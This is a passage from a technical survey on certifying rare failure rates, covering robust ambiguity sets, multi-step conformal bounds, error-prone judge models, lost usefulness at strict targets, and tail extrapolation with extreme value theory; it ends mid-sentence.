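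The first measure of closeness was KL divergence, with a radius of 0.1. When demand had light tails, meaning that the probability of extreme demand falls quickly with its size, the robust design cost 33% more than the ordinary one at ε = 0.05 and 120% more at ε = 0.008. When demand had heavy tails, meaning that this probability falls only as a power of the size, the robust design cost 235% and 9,067% more at the same two values of ε.

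KL divergence loosens the bound so much because it penalises large density ratios only weakly. Divergences of this kind average a penalty f(x) over the density ratio x, and the penalty determines how much more likely a rare failure may become. According to Deo and Murthy's formulas, a KL radius of η lets the failure probability grow by a factor of about e^(η/ε). The χ² divergence, which penalises the squared change in the ratio, allows a factor of about 2η/ε. With a penalty that grows exponentially, the factor is roughly the logarithm of η/ε.

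The table applies these formulas to a single supplier whose demand exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, again with η = 0.1.

| Penalty f(x) | How much likelier failure may become at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Capacity needed at ε = 10⁻³ | Capacity needed at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shift allowed | no change | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| (x−1)²eˣ | 9.5 times | 8.3 | 16.1 |
| (x−1)²/2 (χ²) | 200,000 times | 12.2 | 26.0 |
| x ln x (KL) | more than 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ times | 107 | about 100,000 |

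Deo and Murthy describe the costs as exponentially higher because the ordinary capacity grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, while the KL capacity grows with 1/ε itself. The χ² set increases capacity by only a constant factor when tails are light, but by a factor that keeps growing as ε shrinks when they are heavy. The exponential penalty increases capacity by at most a logarithmic factor in both cases.

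Wasserstein distance, another common choice, measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving a tiny probability a very long way adds little to this distance, so the ambiguity set always includes heavy-tailed distributions. Deo and Murthy found that the resulting designs are exponentially more expensive when the real tails are light, and more expensive by a factor that is a power of the ordinary cost when they are heavy.

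Sets of distributions defined only by their mean and variance have the same weakness. To keep the failure rate below 10⁻⁶ under every distribution with a given mean and variance, a designer needs a margin of 1,000 standard deviations, compared with 4.75 for a normal distribution.

Costs rise by at most a constant factor if the designer fixes the distribution of demand at each centre and allows any dependence between centres. This protects against demand peaking at several centres at once, but not against the peaks becoming larger.

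An inexpensive design can still be impossible to certify by testing. Deo and Murthy's comparison assumes that the central distribution is known, including its tails. A tester who has only samples must demonstrate the stricter failure rate directly. For the χ² set at ε = 10⁻⁶, that rate is 5 × 10⁻¹², and demonstrating it takes about 600 billion cases without a failure. The exponential penalty requires about 28 million such cases.

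PAC-Bayes bounds can also cover distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) bounds a controller's average cost under every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the training distribution. The bound adds r × L to the usual training cost and KL penalty, where L limits how fast the cost can change with the disturbances. The KL penalty shrinks as n grows, but r × L does not. However, L depends on the controller, so the optimiser can reduce r × L by choosing a less sensitive one.

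In a test on a simple simulated system with ten time steps and r = 0.08, shifting the average disturbance raised the cost above the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound at every sample size. The robust bound held, and the robust controller performed better on the shifted data.

This bound limits an average cost, and it works poorly for rare failures. A failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite L. The designer could replace the jump with a cost that rises gradually over a safety margin m, which gives L = 1/m. With r = 0.08, the penalty would fall below 10⁻⁶ only if m exceeded 80,000, whereas the typical disturbance in the example was 0.02.

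### Guarantees over many steps

An error at any step may ruin a whole run. The simplest way to limit this risk is the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality or a Bonferroni correction. The chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances of failure at each step. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used this bound in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* when predicting the movements of other agents around a robot. For an overall error rate of ε over T steps, they calibrated each step at ε/T.

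If ε = 1% is divided evenly over 100 steps, each step is allowed an error rate of 10⁻⁴, and a finite prediction region requires 9,999 calibration trajectories. Giving each trajectory a single score, based on its worst step, reduces the requirement to 99. For 95% confidence that the guarantee holds for the particular calibration set used, the per-step method needs about 76,000 trajectories and the worst-step method needs 299. The worst-step method treats each trajectory as one case, as does a holdout test of complete runs.

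The union bound is looser when failures at different steps happen together. If steps fail independently, the bound is almost exact when ε is small. If the same few trajectories fail at every step, the true failure rate for the run is only 1/T of the bound. Prediction errors usually persist from one step to the next, so the bound is often much higher than the true rate.

Forecasts usually get worse further ahead, so if a worst-step score counts all steps equally, the last step tends to set the threshold and the region for the first step becomes far too wide. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, multiply the error at each step by its own weight before taking the maximum. They choose the weights by solving an optimisation problem on one part of the calibration data, and set the threshold on the rest.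 The guarantee depends on this separation, because otherwise the calibration scores would no longer be comparable with a new score.

They compared the methods at a target error rate of 5%, averaging over 100 trials.

| Task | Steps | Error rate, union bound | Error rate, weighted worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian positions | 20 | 0.55% | 4.4% |
| Altitude of an F16 fighter jet | 25 | 0.7% | 4.7% |

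The worst-step method used almost all of the permitted errors, which allowed much smaller regions. The improvement was greater for pedestrians, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to the longer tails of those prediction errors. With long tails, moving from the 95th percentile to the 99.75th makes a region much wider. Both methods still need more data for stricter targets. The pedestrian study had 646 calibration trajectories, but an error rate of 10⁻⁴ would require 9,999 with worst-step scores and 199,999 with the union bound.

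Other methods reduce the looseness by assuming or estimating more. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates the one-step error, then widens the regions for later steps using a limit on how fast errors can grow. In its simulations, this gave much smaller regions than an unweighted worst-step score. The regions can still grow quickly over long horizons. For example, if each step can enlarge earlier errors by 10%, the region at step 100 is more than 100,000 times as wide as the region at step 1.

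*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) calibrates each forecast on similar past cases. Over both 3 and 10 steps, its typical regions were smaller than those from the union bound, and joint coverage was close to the target. However, when few similar cases are available, one extreme score can enlarge the region, and this will usually happen at very small ε.

Estimating the dependence between steps can also produce bounds that miss their coverage target. *TRACE-CRC* (2026), a study of wireless channel prediction, found that the union bound covered 96.8% of trajectories with an average radius of 20.00. An existing method that models the dependence cut the radius to 14.87 but covered only 89.2%, below the target.

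A worst-step method needs scores that a user may not have. Li considers pipelines whose stages come from different vendors and report only whether they passed or failed. Auditing complete runs gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound when the audit was large enough, but a looser limit when it included too few runs. When Li used only a certificate for each stage and a bound on how often pairs of stages fail together, the gain averaged 0.6%.

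Li also proves that subtracting the overlap between each pair of failures is an unsafe correction. It gives the exact risk for two stages, but with three or more it can subtract the same joint failure several times and understate the risk.

Worst-step scores cover only runs as long as the calibration trajectories. If an operator chains ten 100-step runs, each with a 1% limit, the limit for the whole sequence rises to 10%.

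### When the judge makes mistakes

Someone or something has to decide whether each case is a violation. For language models, this is often a judge model. Let a be its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, and d its detection rate, the share of real violations that it flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the formula for the flagged rate:

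a + (d − a)V.

If the system never fails, a judge with a false-alarm rate of *a* still flags that share of its outputs. A tester who counts every flag as a violation therefore cannot certify a violation rate below *a*, even with unlimited data. If *a* is 1%, this floor is 10,000 times a target of 10⁻⁶.

Real judges often have higher error rates than that. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which examines language-model agents with long-term memory, reports its judge's errors on 855 cases. For breaches of confidentiality, the judge raised 95 false alarms among 793 cases without a breach, or 12%, and missed 1 of 62 breaches. For unauthorised actions, it raised 26 false alarms among 791 cases without a violation, or 3.3%, and missed 9 of 64 violations, or 14%.

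People can remove false alarms by reviewing every flagged case. With three million test cases and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that means about 30,000 reviews. But nobody reviews the cases that the judge passes, so missed violations remain, and because of them certificates are false more often than their stated confidence level implies.

Suppose a tester runs the minimum number of cases, finds no confirmed violation, and certifies a violation rate of at most ε. If the system's true rate is just above ε, the chance of this wrong certification should be β. If the judge detects only a share d of violations, the chance is about β^d. A judge that misses half of the violations therefore raises the chance from 5% to 22%, or from 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the judge misses every violation of one kind, the test gives no bound on the rate of that kind.

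If the detection rate d were known, the tester could solve this problem by certifying ε/d instead of ε. But estimates of d are uncertain. With one miss in 62 breaches, the true miss rate could be as high as 7.4% at 95% confidence.

Feng and colleagues correct for both kinds of error. They estimate a and d on a small set of human-labelled cases, then allow for the uncertainty in those estimates by adjusting the pass mark on a large set with only judge labels. This can reduce the number of human labels needed at moderate failure rates, and one of their main illustrations uses a target of 25%.

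At very low failure rates, the correction needs more human labels than a direct test, because the tester has to know the judge's false-alarm rate, a, precisely enough to notice a difference of size ε. Even if the system never fails and the judge detects every violation with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the correction formula requires about 27,000 human-labelled cases for an even chance of certifying 10⁻³ at β = 0.05. A direct test with human labels needs 2,995. For 10⁻⁶, the correction requires about 27 billion labels and a direct test about three million.

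The theorem on when a judge helps leads to the same comparison. When failures are rare and the judge detects them all, it helps only if its false-alarm rate is below the system's failure rate. To help certify a system that fails once in a million cases, the judge would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per million acceptable outputs.

Feng and colleagues describe their control of false certificates as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem adds error terms that shrink only in inverse proportion to the square roots of the sample sizes. One of these sizes is the number of human-labelled violations, which is tiny when failures are rare. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate then, and suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

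*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to ranges estimated from human labels. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The method uses 75% intervals for the error rates and deliberately accepts some bias, so it improves the estimate but does not provide a safety bound.

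Measuring the judge's detection rate requires examples of violations, and a random sample from a system that fails once in a million cases will rarely contain any. Testers can write violations themselves or provoke them with unusual prompts, but the judge may detect a smaller share of the violations that arise in ordinary use.

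## How much usefulness is lost as the target tightens

A developer who cannot collect more cases can still meet a stricter target by letting the system do less. A drone can stay on the ground in windy weather, and a chatbot can leave hard questions unanswered. Some of this loss is necessary for safety, because some of those flights and answers would have gone wrong. The rest is excess loss, from cases the system would have handled well but the developer gives up because the bound is loose or the system cannot distinguish its good cases from its bad ones.

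### Safe regions for neural controllers

Lin and Bansal measured the loss as a volume. Their main task has three cars that drive at a constant speed and can only steer. The state consists of nine numbers that give the cars' positions and headings, and two cars collide when they come within a fixed distance of each other. From some starting states, no steering can prevent a collision. These states form the *backward reachable tube*, and a safe controller has to keep the cars out of it.

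Engineers traditionally compute the tube on a grid, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables and becomes impractical beyond about five. Lin and Bansal instead used DeepReach, a neural network that learns to assign each state a value for how close the cars will come to colliding if they steer as well as possible. The network also supplies the steering. Because these values can be wrong, Lin and Bansal call a state safe only if its value exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold shrinks the safe region and usually makes it safer. They then simulate the cars from random states in the region and use the results to certify the region with what is effectively a holdout bound.

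An earlier version of the method could certify only a region with no collisions in the sample. For the three cars, that region had a volume of 0.56, apparently as a fraction of all states, with a certified safety level of 99.999% (ε = 10⁻⁵). Allowing some collisions increased the certified volume by 45%, to 0.81, but lowered the safety level to 99.974%, which is 26 times the certified failure rate. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the volume was 0.782, so most of the loss in volume came between ε = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵.

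At the looser setting, about three quarters of the certified failure rate is real network error, and the rest comes from the bound. In one three-car example, Lin and Bansal found 731 collisions in 3,684,118 simulations, a rate of 0.0198%. At their confidence level of β = 10⁻¹⁶, the holdout bound is about 0.0265%. They also found that, at a fixed safety level, more simulations enlarged the certified region only up to a limit.

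The extreme confidence matters more at ε = 10⁻⁵. The sample of 3,684,118 is exactly the minimum size for that target at β = 10⁻¹⁶, so a single collision prevents certification. A region ten times safer than the target would pass only 2.5% of the time. At β = 0.05, the same number of simulations would be enough to certify 10⁻⁵ with up to 26 collisions. Some of the volume lost between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ was therefore probably safe enough, but was excluded because the required confidence was so high.

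Lin and Bansal recovered more volume by retraining the network on its own errors. They simulated the outcome from a sample of states and trained the network to predict it, giving overcautious errors a thousandth of the weight of overconfident ones. The table gives the volumes they certified at ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| Task | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.80 |
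| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

The steering and the rocket's controls stayed the same throughout. The added volume consists entirely of states the controller could already handle but the network had ranked too low or mixed with dangerous ones. The clearest case is the no-go task, in which the rocket has to avoid obstacles on its way to the landing zone. Before retraining, no threshold gave a region that met the target, so the result was vacuous. More simulations would probably not have helped, because the problem was the network's ranking of states.

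### Choosing the region after seeing the collisions

Lin and Bansal's certificate is valid for a region fixed before sampling, so a tester who tries many thresholds and keeps the largest region that passes has to divide β among them. This correction hardly matters at β = 10⁻¹⁶, because even without it, the chance that any of 1,000 certificates is false is at most 10⁻¹³. At β = 0.05, correcting for 1,000 thresholds would raise the minimum sample from about 3/ε to 9.9/ε.

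A tester can avoid the correction by fixing the list of thresholds in advance, starting with the smallest region, and stopping at the first region that fails. The tester can issue a false certificate only if the first region on the list whose true failure rate exceeds ε passes its test, which happens with probability at most β. This holds even if the tester uses the same simulations for every region. The final test must still exclude the states used for retraining.

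### The unavoidable cost when the distribution is known

Nobody knows the largest safe region that a perfect method would find for the three cars. In simpler optimisation problems, mathematicians can calculate the best achievable result at each ε by assuming that the designer knows the distribution exactly. Any remaining loss in performance then comes from the target itself.

Deo and Murthy ask how much capacity an electricity distributor must add to halve the chance of a serious shortage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. They prove that, as the allowed chance of a shortage shrinks, the tails of the individual demands determine how fast the minimum cost grows, regardless of how the demands depend on each other. This makes the designer's task somewhat easier, because the joint behaviour of several extreme demands is very hard to estimate.

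If demand on a single supplier exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, halving a 10⁻³ risk of shortage takes 10% more capacity. If the probability falls only as x⁻², it takes 41% more. Tightening the target from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles the required capacity under the exponential tail and multiplies it by about 32 under the power law. A better bound or a larger sample cannot reduce these increases.

### What scenario and CVaR methods add

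Blanchet and colleagues study the corresponding problem for profit, using linear programs in which a decision-maker maximises profit while keeping the probability of an excessive loss at or below ε. Suppose a bank chooses its exposure x to a risk L, and the loss xL may exceed 1 with probability at most ε. The best exposure is 1/r, where r is the level that L exceeds with probability ε. As ε shrinks, r grows, so even the best achievable profit falls towards zero. Blanchet and colleagues compare this optimum with the results of two common methods.

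The scenario method draws k values of L and chooses the largest exposure that keeps the loss within the limit in all of them. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) method requires the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases to stay within the limit. This is stricter than the original requirement, but it makes the problem convex and therefore easier to solve.

Under heavy tails, where the probability that L exceeds r falls as r⁻ᵃ with a > 1, the CVaR method keeps a fraction 1−1/a of the optimal profit as ε approaches zero. That is half when a = 2 and three quarters when a = 4. The rest is lost because a heavy-tailed loss that exceeds the limit tends to exceed it by a wide margin, which puts the average over the worst cases well above the smallest of them. Under light tails the margin becomes negligible, and the fraction tends to 1.

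Deo and Murthy find the same pattern for costs and propose a simple repair. Under heavy tails, the CVaR design is, in the limit, a scaled-up copy of the optimal one, so the designer can shrink it step by step until the original requirement only just holds. This requires calculating violation probabilities close to ε, which is easy when the distribution is known but hard when the designer has only a sample.

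For the scenario method, Blanchet and colleagues use a sample-size rule from 2006, which requires roughly (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d ln(2/ε)) scenarios when the designer has d parameters to set. Under heavy tails, the ratio of the resulting profit to the optimum falls to zero as ε shrinks, but very slowly, in proportion to (ln(1/ε))^(−1/a). It falls because the rule requires too many scenarios, by a factor that grows with ln(1/ε). With the exact condition of Campi and Garatti, the sample grows only in proportion to 1/ε for a fixed number of parameters, and the ratio does not fall to zero. It still stays random however many scenarios the designer draws, because the largest of many heavy-tailed losses never settles near a predictable value.

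The theorems of Blanchet and colleagues imply that, under light tails, the ratio of the scenario profit to the optimal profit tends to 1 as ε shrinks, although the paper states that the profit becomes a vanishing fraction of the optimum in this case too. By Theorem 1, the optimal profit is proportional to 1/q⁻¹(ln(1/ε)), where q describes how fast the tail falls. Theorem 3, read with the scaling its proof uses, gives a scenario profit of the same constant times 1/q⁻¹(ln k). Under the 2006 rule, k grows faster than 1/ε, but ln k exceeds ln(1/ε) by only about ln ln(1/ε). The ratio of the two logarithms therefore tends to 1, and so does the ratio of the profits.

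The next table gives the bank's profit as a share of the optimum, with β = 0.05. For the scenario method, the figures are medians over possible samples. The light tail is e⁻ʳ and the heavy tail is r⁻².

| Tail | Target ε | Scenarios, 2006 rule | Scenarios, exact condition | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10⁻³ | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| Light | 10⁻⁶ | 78% | 90% | 93% |
| Light | 10⁻⁹ | 83% | 93% | 95% |
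| Heavy | 10⁻³ | 18% | 48% | 50% |
| Heavy | 10⁻⁶ | 14% | 48% | 50% |
| Heavy | 10⁻⁹ | 12% | 48% | 50% |

With light tails, the extra profit lost by using a conservative method shrinks as the target tightens, because profit depends on ε only through its logarithm. This insensitivity also means that judging a design by profit alone can hide a safety problem. Blanchet and colleagues give an example with n independent risks in which a design based on the limiting formula earns almost the optimal profit but breaks the limit about n times as often as allowed.

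### Prediction sets for classifiers

A classifier meets a stricter target by returning longer lists of answers, called prediction sets. Some of the extra length is unavoidable because, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian*, prediction sets cannot be arbitrarily small when the input leaves the correct label uncertain. Each further gain in coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer, also requires adding more answers than the last. An efficient set includes the most likely answers first, so the remaining ones are increasingly improbable. If each remaining answer has a probability of 0.001, raising coverage from 99% to 99.9% takes an average of nine more answers per case.

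Some usefulness is already lost at loose targets. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) compared three conformal scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaged the results over several networks. APS adds up the probabilities of the most likely classes, RAPS also penalizes large prediction sets, and SAPS relies mainly on the order of the classes. *Raman Spectrum Matching with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) measured set sizes for a network that identifies bacteria from the light they scatter.

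| Task and score | Average set size at 90% coverage | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, APS | 20.95 | 44.67 | – |
| ImageNet, RAPS | 3.29 | 8.57 | – |
| ImageNet, SAPS | 2.98 | 7.55 | – |
| Bacteria | 2 | – | 7 |

Halving ε from 10% to 5% more than doubled the average set size for all three ImageNet scores. The choice of score mattered even more: RAPS at 95% coverage gave sets less than half as large as those of APS at 90%. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) found a similar gap on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images. With the same network and the same 90% target, APS returned 50.8 classes on average and RAPS returned 6.18. The choice of score therefore accounted for at least 44 unnecessary classes in the average APS set.

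Better methods may reduce set size by less at strict targets. *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (2025) tested two methods for labels with a natural order, using photographs of faces. The methods cut the average set size by about 40% at 90% coverage, 36% at 95% and 25% at 99%. This is only one dataset, and published comparisons rarely reach 99.9%, so set sizes at the targets engineers specify are largely unmeasured.

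For numerical predictions, *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) gives an upper bound on the difference between a conformal interval's length and the ideal length. The bound is small only when the training and calibration sets are both much larger than 1/ε². At ε = 10⁻³, that means well over a million cases in each, whereas 999 calibration cases are enough for a finite interval. Because this is an upper bound, real intervals may approach the ideal length with less data.

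A user who can act on only a few answers may prefer to limit the length of the list. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the user choose the maximum set size and calculates the coverage it can guarantee. A doctor with time to investigate three diagnoses would get at most three, with a valid but possibly low coverage guarantee. The trade-off between set size and coverage remains, but the loss is easier to see because it now appears in the guarantee.

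### What language models keep after filtering

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, shorten its answer instead. They split the answer into separate claims, score each one and delete those that score below a threshold. A violation occurs if any false claim remains. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then set the final threshold at the usual conformal quantile of these values. An empty answer counts as correct, so the method can meet any target by deleting everything.

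Mohri and Hashimoto applied the filter to GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and checked the claims by hand. Their best practical score counted how many of five additional answers repeated the claim. For short biographies, the filter raised the share of fully correct answers from 25–30% to about 80% and removed about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, a gain of about 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10%. With 50 calibration answers, the filter would delete every claim if ε were set below about 2%.

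Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, argue that factuality alone is a poor measure because it rewards empty answers. So they also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims were enough to answer the question. The filtered answers became much less useful at high factuality targets across biographies, mathematics and search questions. Using a larger language model to score the claims did not reliably help. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

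Some true claims were also replaced with plausible false ones. When a quarter of the claims in both the calibration and test data were false, the filter still met its target but left many more answers empty than before. How much usefulness is lost at a given ε therefore depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The model searched Wikipedia for evidence, decided when to search again, and wrote an answer for the filter. The table covers three sets of 60 questions. An answer is "left" if at least one of its claims passes the filter, and "fully supported" if the evidence supports every claim in it.

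| Questions | Fully supported, no filter | Answers left, 80% target | Answers left, 90% target | Answers left, 95% target | Fully supported among those left, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.4% | 97.7% | 79.6% | 36.5% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 79.3% | 51.4% | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 98.5% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 95.6% |

Much of this loss is unnecessary. On Natural Questions, 65% of the answers contained no unsupported claims before filtering. A perfect filter would leave all of those intact, however strict the target, but the actual filter left only 17% of answers with any content. The filter scores a claim by how closely it resembles a retrieved passage and how closely that passage resembles the search query, but a false claim can easily resemble a passage on the same subject.

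The small calibration set also contributed. With only 30 calibration questions, the threshold for the 95% target is the highest of the 30 calibration scores, which corresponds to a target of 96.8%. Any stricter target than that would have removed every claim from every answer. The percentages are rough, because each comes from only 60 questions and GPT-6 Luna judged which of its own claims had support.

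Older models lost even more in Rehman and Yeh (2026), *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. At the 95% target, the filter kept between 4% and 31% of the claims, and between 10% and 51% of the answers still had any content. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers with any content from 65% to 10%, but raised the share of those that were fully supported only from 70% to 72%. The system met the stricter target almost entirely by not answering. Of the answers that remained, 28% contained an unsupported claim, even though the guarantee sounded like 95% reliability.

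The violation probability equals the share of questions answered times the error rate among those answers. If the filter cannot push that error rate below e, the system can answer at most a fraction ε/e of all questions to meet a target violation probability of ε. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, e was about 11% at the strictest setting. At that error rate, a target of ε = 10⁻⁴ would let the model answer about one question in 1,100.

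Generating better answers may therefore help more than deleting claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws new answers from the model's distribution restricted to answers whose claims have high confidence scores. At the same factuality target, these answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when the claims depended on each other, as the steps of a mathematical solution do. At strict thresholds, however, the model may assign little or no probability to any answer that qualifies, which makes the restricted distribution hard to estimate from samples.

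## Extrapolating beyond the data with assumptions about tails

A developer with too few cases can also try to meet a strict target by making an assumption about the cases the sample missed. The sample-size floor exists because a system might fail on a small set of inputs and work perfectly everywhere else. But if failures are more extreme versions of the same errors as near misses, the near misses can help the developer estimate how often failures happen.

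Suppose a drone lands 1,000 times on a pad with a radius of 5 metres and never misses. The holdout bound on its miss rate at β = 0.05 is 0.3%. Suppose the flight log also shows that 50 landings ended more than 2 metres from the centre, 10 ended more than 2.8 metres away and 2 ended more than 3.6 metres away. Each extra 0.8 metres divides the count by about five. If that pattern continues, about one landing in 8,000 misses the pad. This estimate depends on the pattern continuing, and the sample contains no evidence that it does.

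### The generalized Pareto tail

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a regular pattern. Take a quantity X, such as the landing error, and look only at the values above a high threshold u. For most well-known distributions, the excess over u approaches a single family of curves as u rises, the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the units, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large values become rarer. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls as a power of x. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x−u)/σ), a light tail. If ξ is negative, X has a maximum, at u − σ/ξ. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares the result to the central limit theorem, which likewise gives one limiting form for many distributions.

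The extrapolated rate depends heavily on ξ. The table uses the landing example, with 5% of landings beyond u = 2 metres and σ = 0.5 metres.

| Shape ξ | Estimated chance of missing the 5-metre pad | Error exceeded once in a million landings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 4.2 m |
| 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 m |
| 0.2 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 21 m |

With only 50 landings above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.14 when ξ is near zero, which is too large to distinguish these three rows reliably. Lowering the threshold brings in more landings and reduces this error, but the generalized Pareto form is a limit for high thresholds and may fit badly at a lower one. Engelke and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. The theory doesn't determine how high the threshold has to be for a particular system.

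A confidence interval for the extrapolated rate accounts for random error in the estimates of σ and ξ, but not for the chance that the tail has a different form. So β now means the probability of a false certificate given that the tail model is correct.

### Extreme conformal prediction

When ε is below 1/(n+1), where ordinary conformal prediction returns an infinite set, Pasche and colleagues extrapolate the threshold from the largest calibration scores. Their method has four steps:

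1. Train a model to predict a very high quantile of the outcome for each input.
2. Score each calibration case by how far the outcome exceeds that prediction.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto tail to the scores above a threshold, such as the top 5%.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the score that a new case exceeds with probability ε₁, and use its upper end as the conformal threshold.

If the interval misses the true quantile with probability at most ε₂, a new case scores below the threshold with probability at least (1−ε₁)(1−ε₂). The new score is below the threshold whenever the threshold is above the true quantile and the score is below that quantile, and the two probabilities can be multiplied because the new case is independent of the calibration set. The user chooses ε₁ and ε₂ so that the product is at least 1−ε, for example by setting both to ε/2.

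For ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 calibration scores, this split requires the method to calculate a 99.9995% confidence interval for the 99.9995th percentile from 50 scores. The split is more conservative than necessary because the proof treats every case as a violation whenever the interval misses the quantile, even though a threshold slightly below the quantile would raise the violation probability only slightly.

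A user who wants a calibration-conditional guarantee can set ε₁ = ε and ε₂ = β instead. The upper end of a 95% interval then gives V ≤ ε with 95% confidence, and this interval is much easier to calculate. As in the original version, the guarantee is valid only if the interval has the stated coverage.

Pasche and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten input variables, using 1,000, 3,163 or 10,000 calibration cases and targets from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, and repeated each experiment 100 times. In most settings, ordinary conformal prediction gave only infinite intervals. Extrapolation could still give finite intervals in those settings, but how reliably it did so and the coverage of those intervals depended on how the method allowed for uncertainty in the tail.

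With heavy-tailed noise, the best estimate of the quantile, used without a confidence interval, gave too little coverage for small calibration sets and strict targets. Bootstrap and delta-method confidence intervals did much better but fell slightly short at the strictest targets. Profile likelihood intervals, the most conservative kind, met the target on average in every setting when the underlying predictions were exact. With predictions from a neural network, they fell slightly short in one setting, at ε = 10⁻⁵ with 10,000 calibration cases. This is surprising because 10,000 was the largest sample. One possible reason is that the threshold stayed at the top 5% of scores, so more data narrowed the interval without making the Pareto form fit any better.

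The profile likelihood calculation was also numerically unstable. With 1,000 cases and the strictest target, it had problems in up to 85% of repetitions, compared with at most 2% for 3,163 cases and none for 10,000. The delta method also had problems with small calibration sets. Pasche and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold or using the bootstrap instead. The bootstrap always gave a finite interval, but it was one of the methods that fell short at strict targets. When the noise had light tails, all three kinds of interval had higher coverage than necessary because they were too wide.

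### Forecasting floods on the Aare

The same paper applies the method to daily forecasts of the river Aare's flow in Bern. The researchers trained several models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated them on the next ten years and tested them on the following 38. They gave more weight to calibration days from the same season, because large flows are more common in late spring and summer. They left out the years after 1999 because of a major shift in the distribution.

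For targets stricter than 5%, the extrapolated intervals met the target with every model. At ε = 10⁻³, they were not much wider than the ordinary conformal intervals, and in some seasons they were narrower. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the ordinary intervals were infinite, while the extrapolated ones stayed reasonably close to the range of the data. Pasche and colleagues show the widths only in graphs. When they varied the calibration period from 3 to 15 years, coverage fell short of the target in a few combinations, but by less than with the other methods.

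This is good evidence at ε = 10⁻³ but weak at 10⁻⁴. The test period has about 13,900 days, so an interval that exactly meets the stricter target would fail about 1.4 times on average. An interval that fails twice as often as allowed would still have a 23% chance of failing no more than once. Even with no failures, the holdout bound at β = 0.05 would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the stricter target, and that assumes the days are independent.

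Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, which they call an unavoidable price of extrapolating.

### The decision-scaled scenario approach

Choi and colleagues use an assumption about the tail to solve scenario optimization problems with far fewer scenarios, in exchange for a stricter version of each constraint. Suppose a supplier needs enough capacity that demand exceeds it with probability at most ε. The ordinary method sets capacity to the largest demand in the sample. The scaled method draws a smaller sample and sets capacity to its largest demand multiplied by a factor s.

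This works because the tails are light. If demand exceeds r with probability exp(−rᵃ), it exceeds sr with probability exp(−sᵃrᵃ), which is the original probability raised to the power sᵃ. To get an exceedance probability of ε after scaling, the supplier only needs ε^(1/sᵃ) before scaling. The number of scenarios therefore falls from order 1/ε to order 1/ε^(1/sᵃ). The tail index a is 1 for exponential demand and 2 for Gaussian demand. With Gaussian demand and s = √2, sᵃ is 2, so a target of 10⁻⁶ takes about 10³ scenarios instead of 10⁶, ignoring constant factors. For one parameter and β = 0.05, the explicit rule that Choi and colleagues use requires 7,992 scenarios instead of about 8 million.

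They tested the method on three problems, with β = 0.01 and targets from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵:
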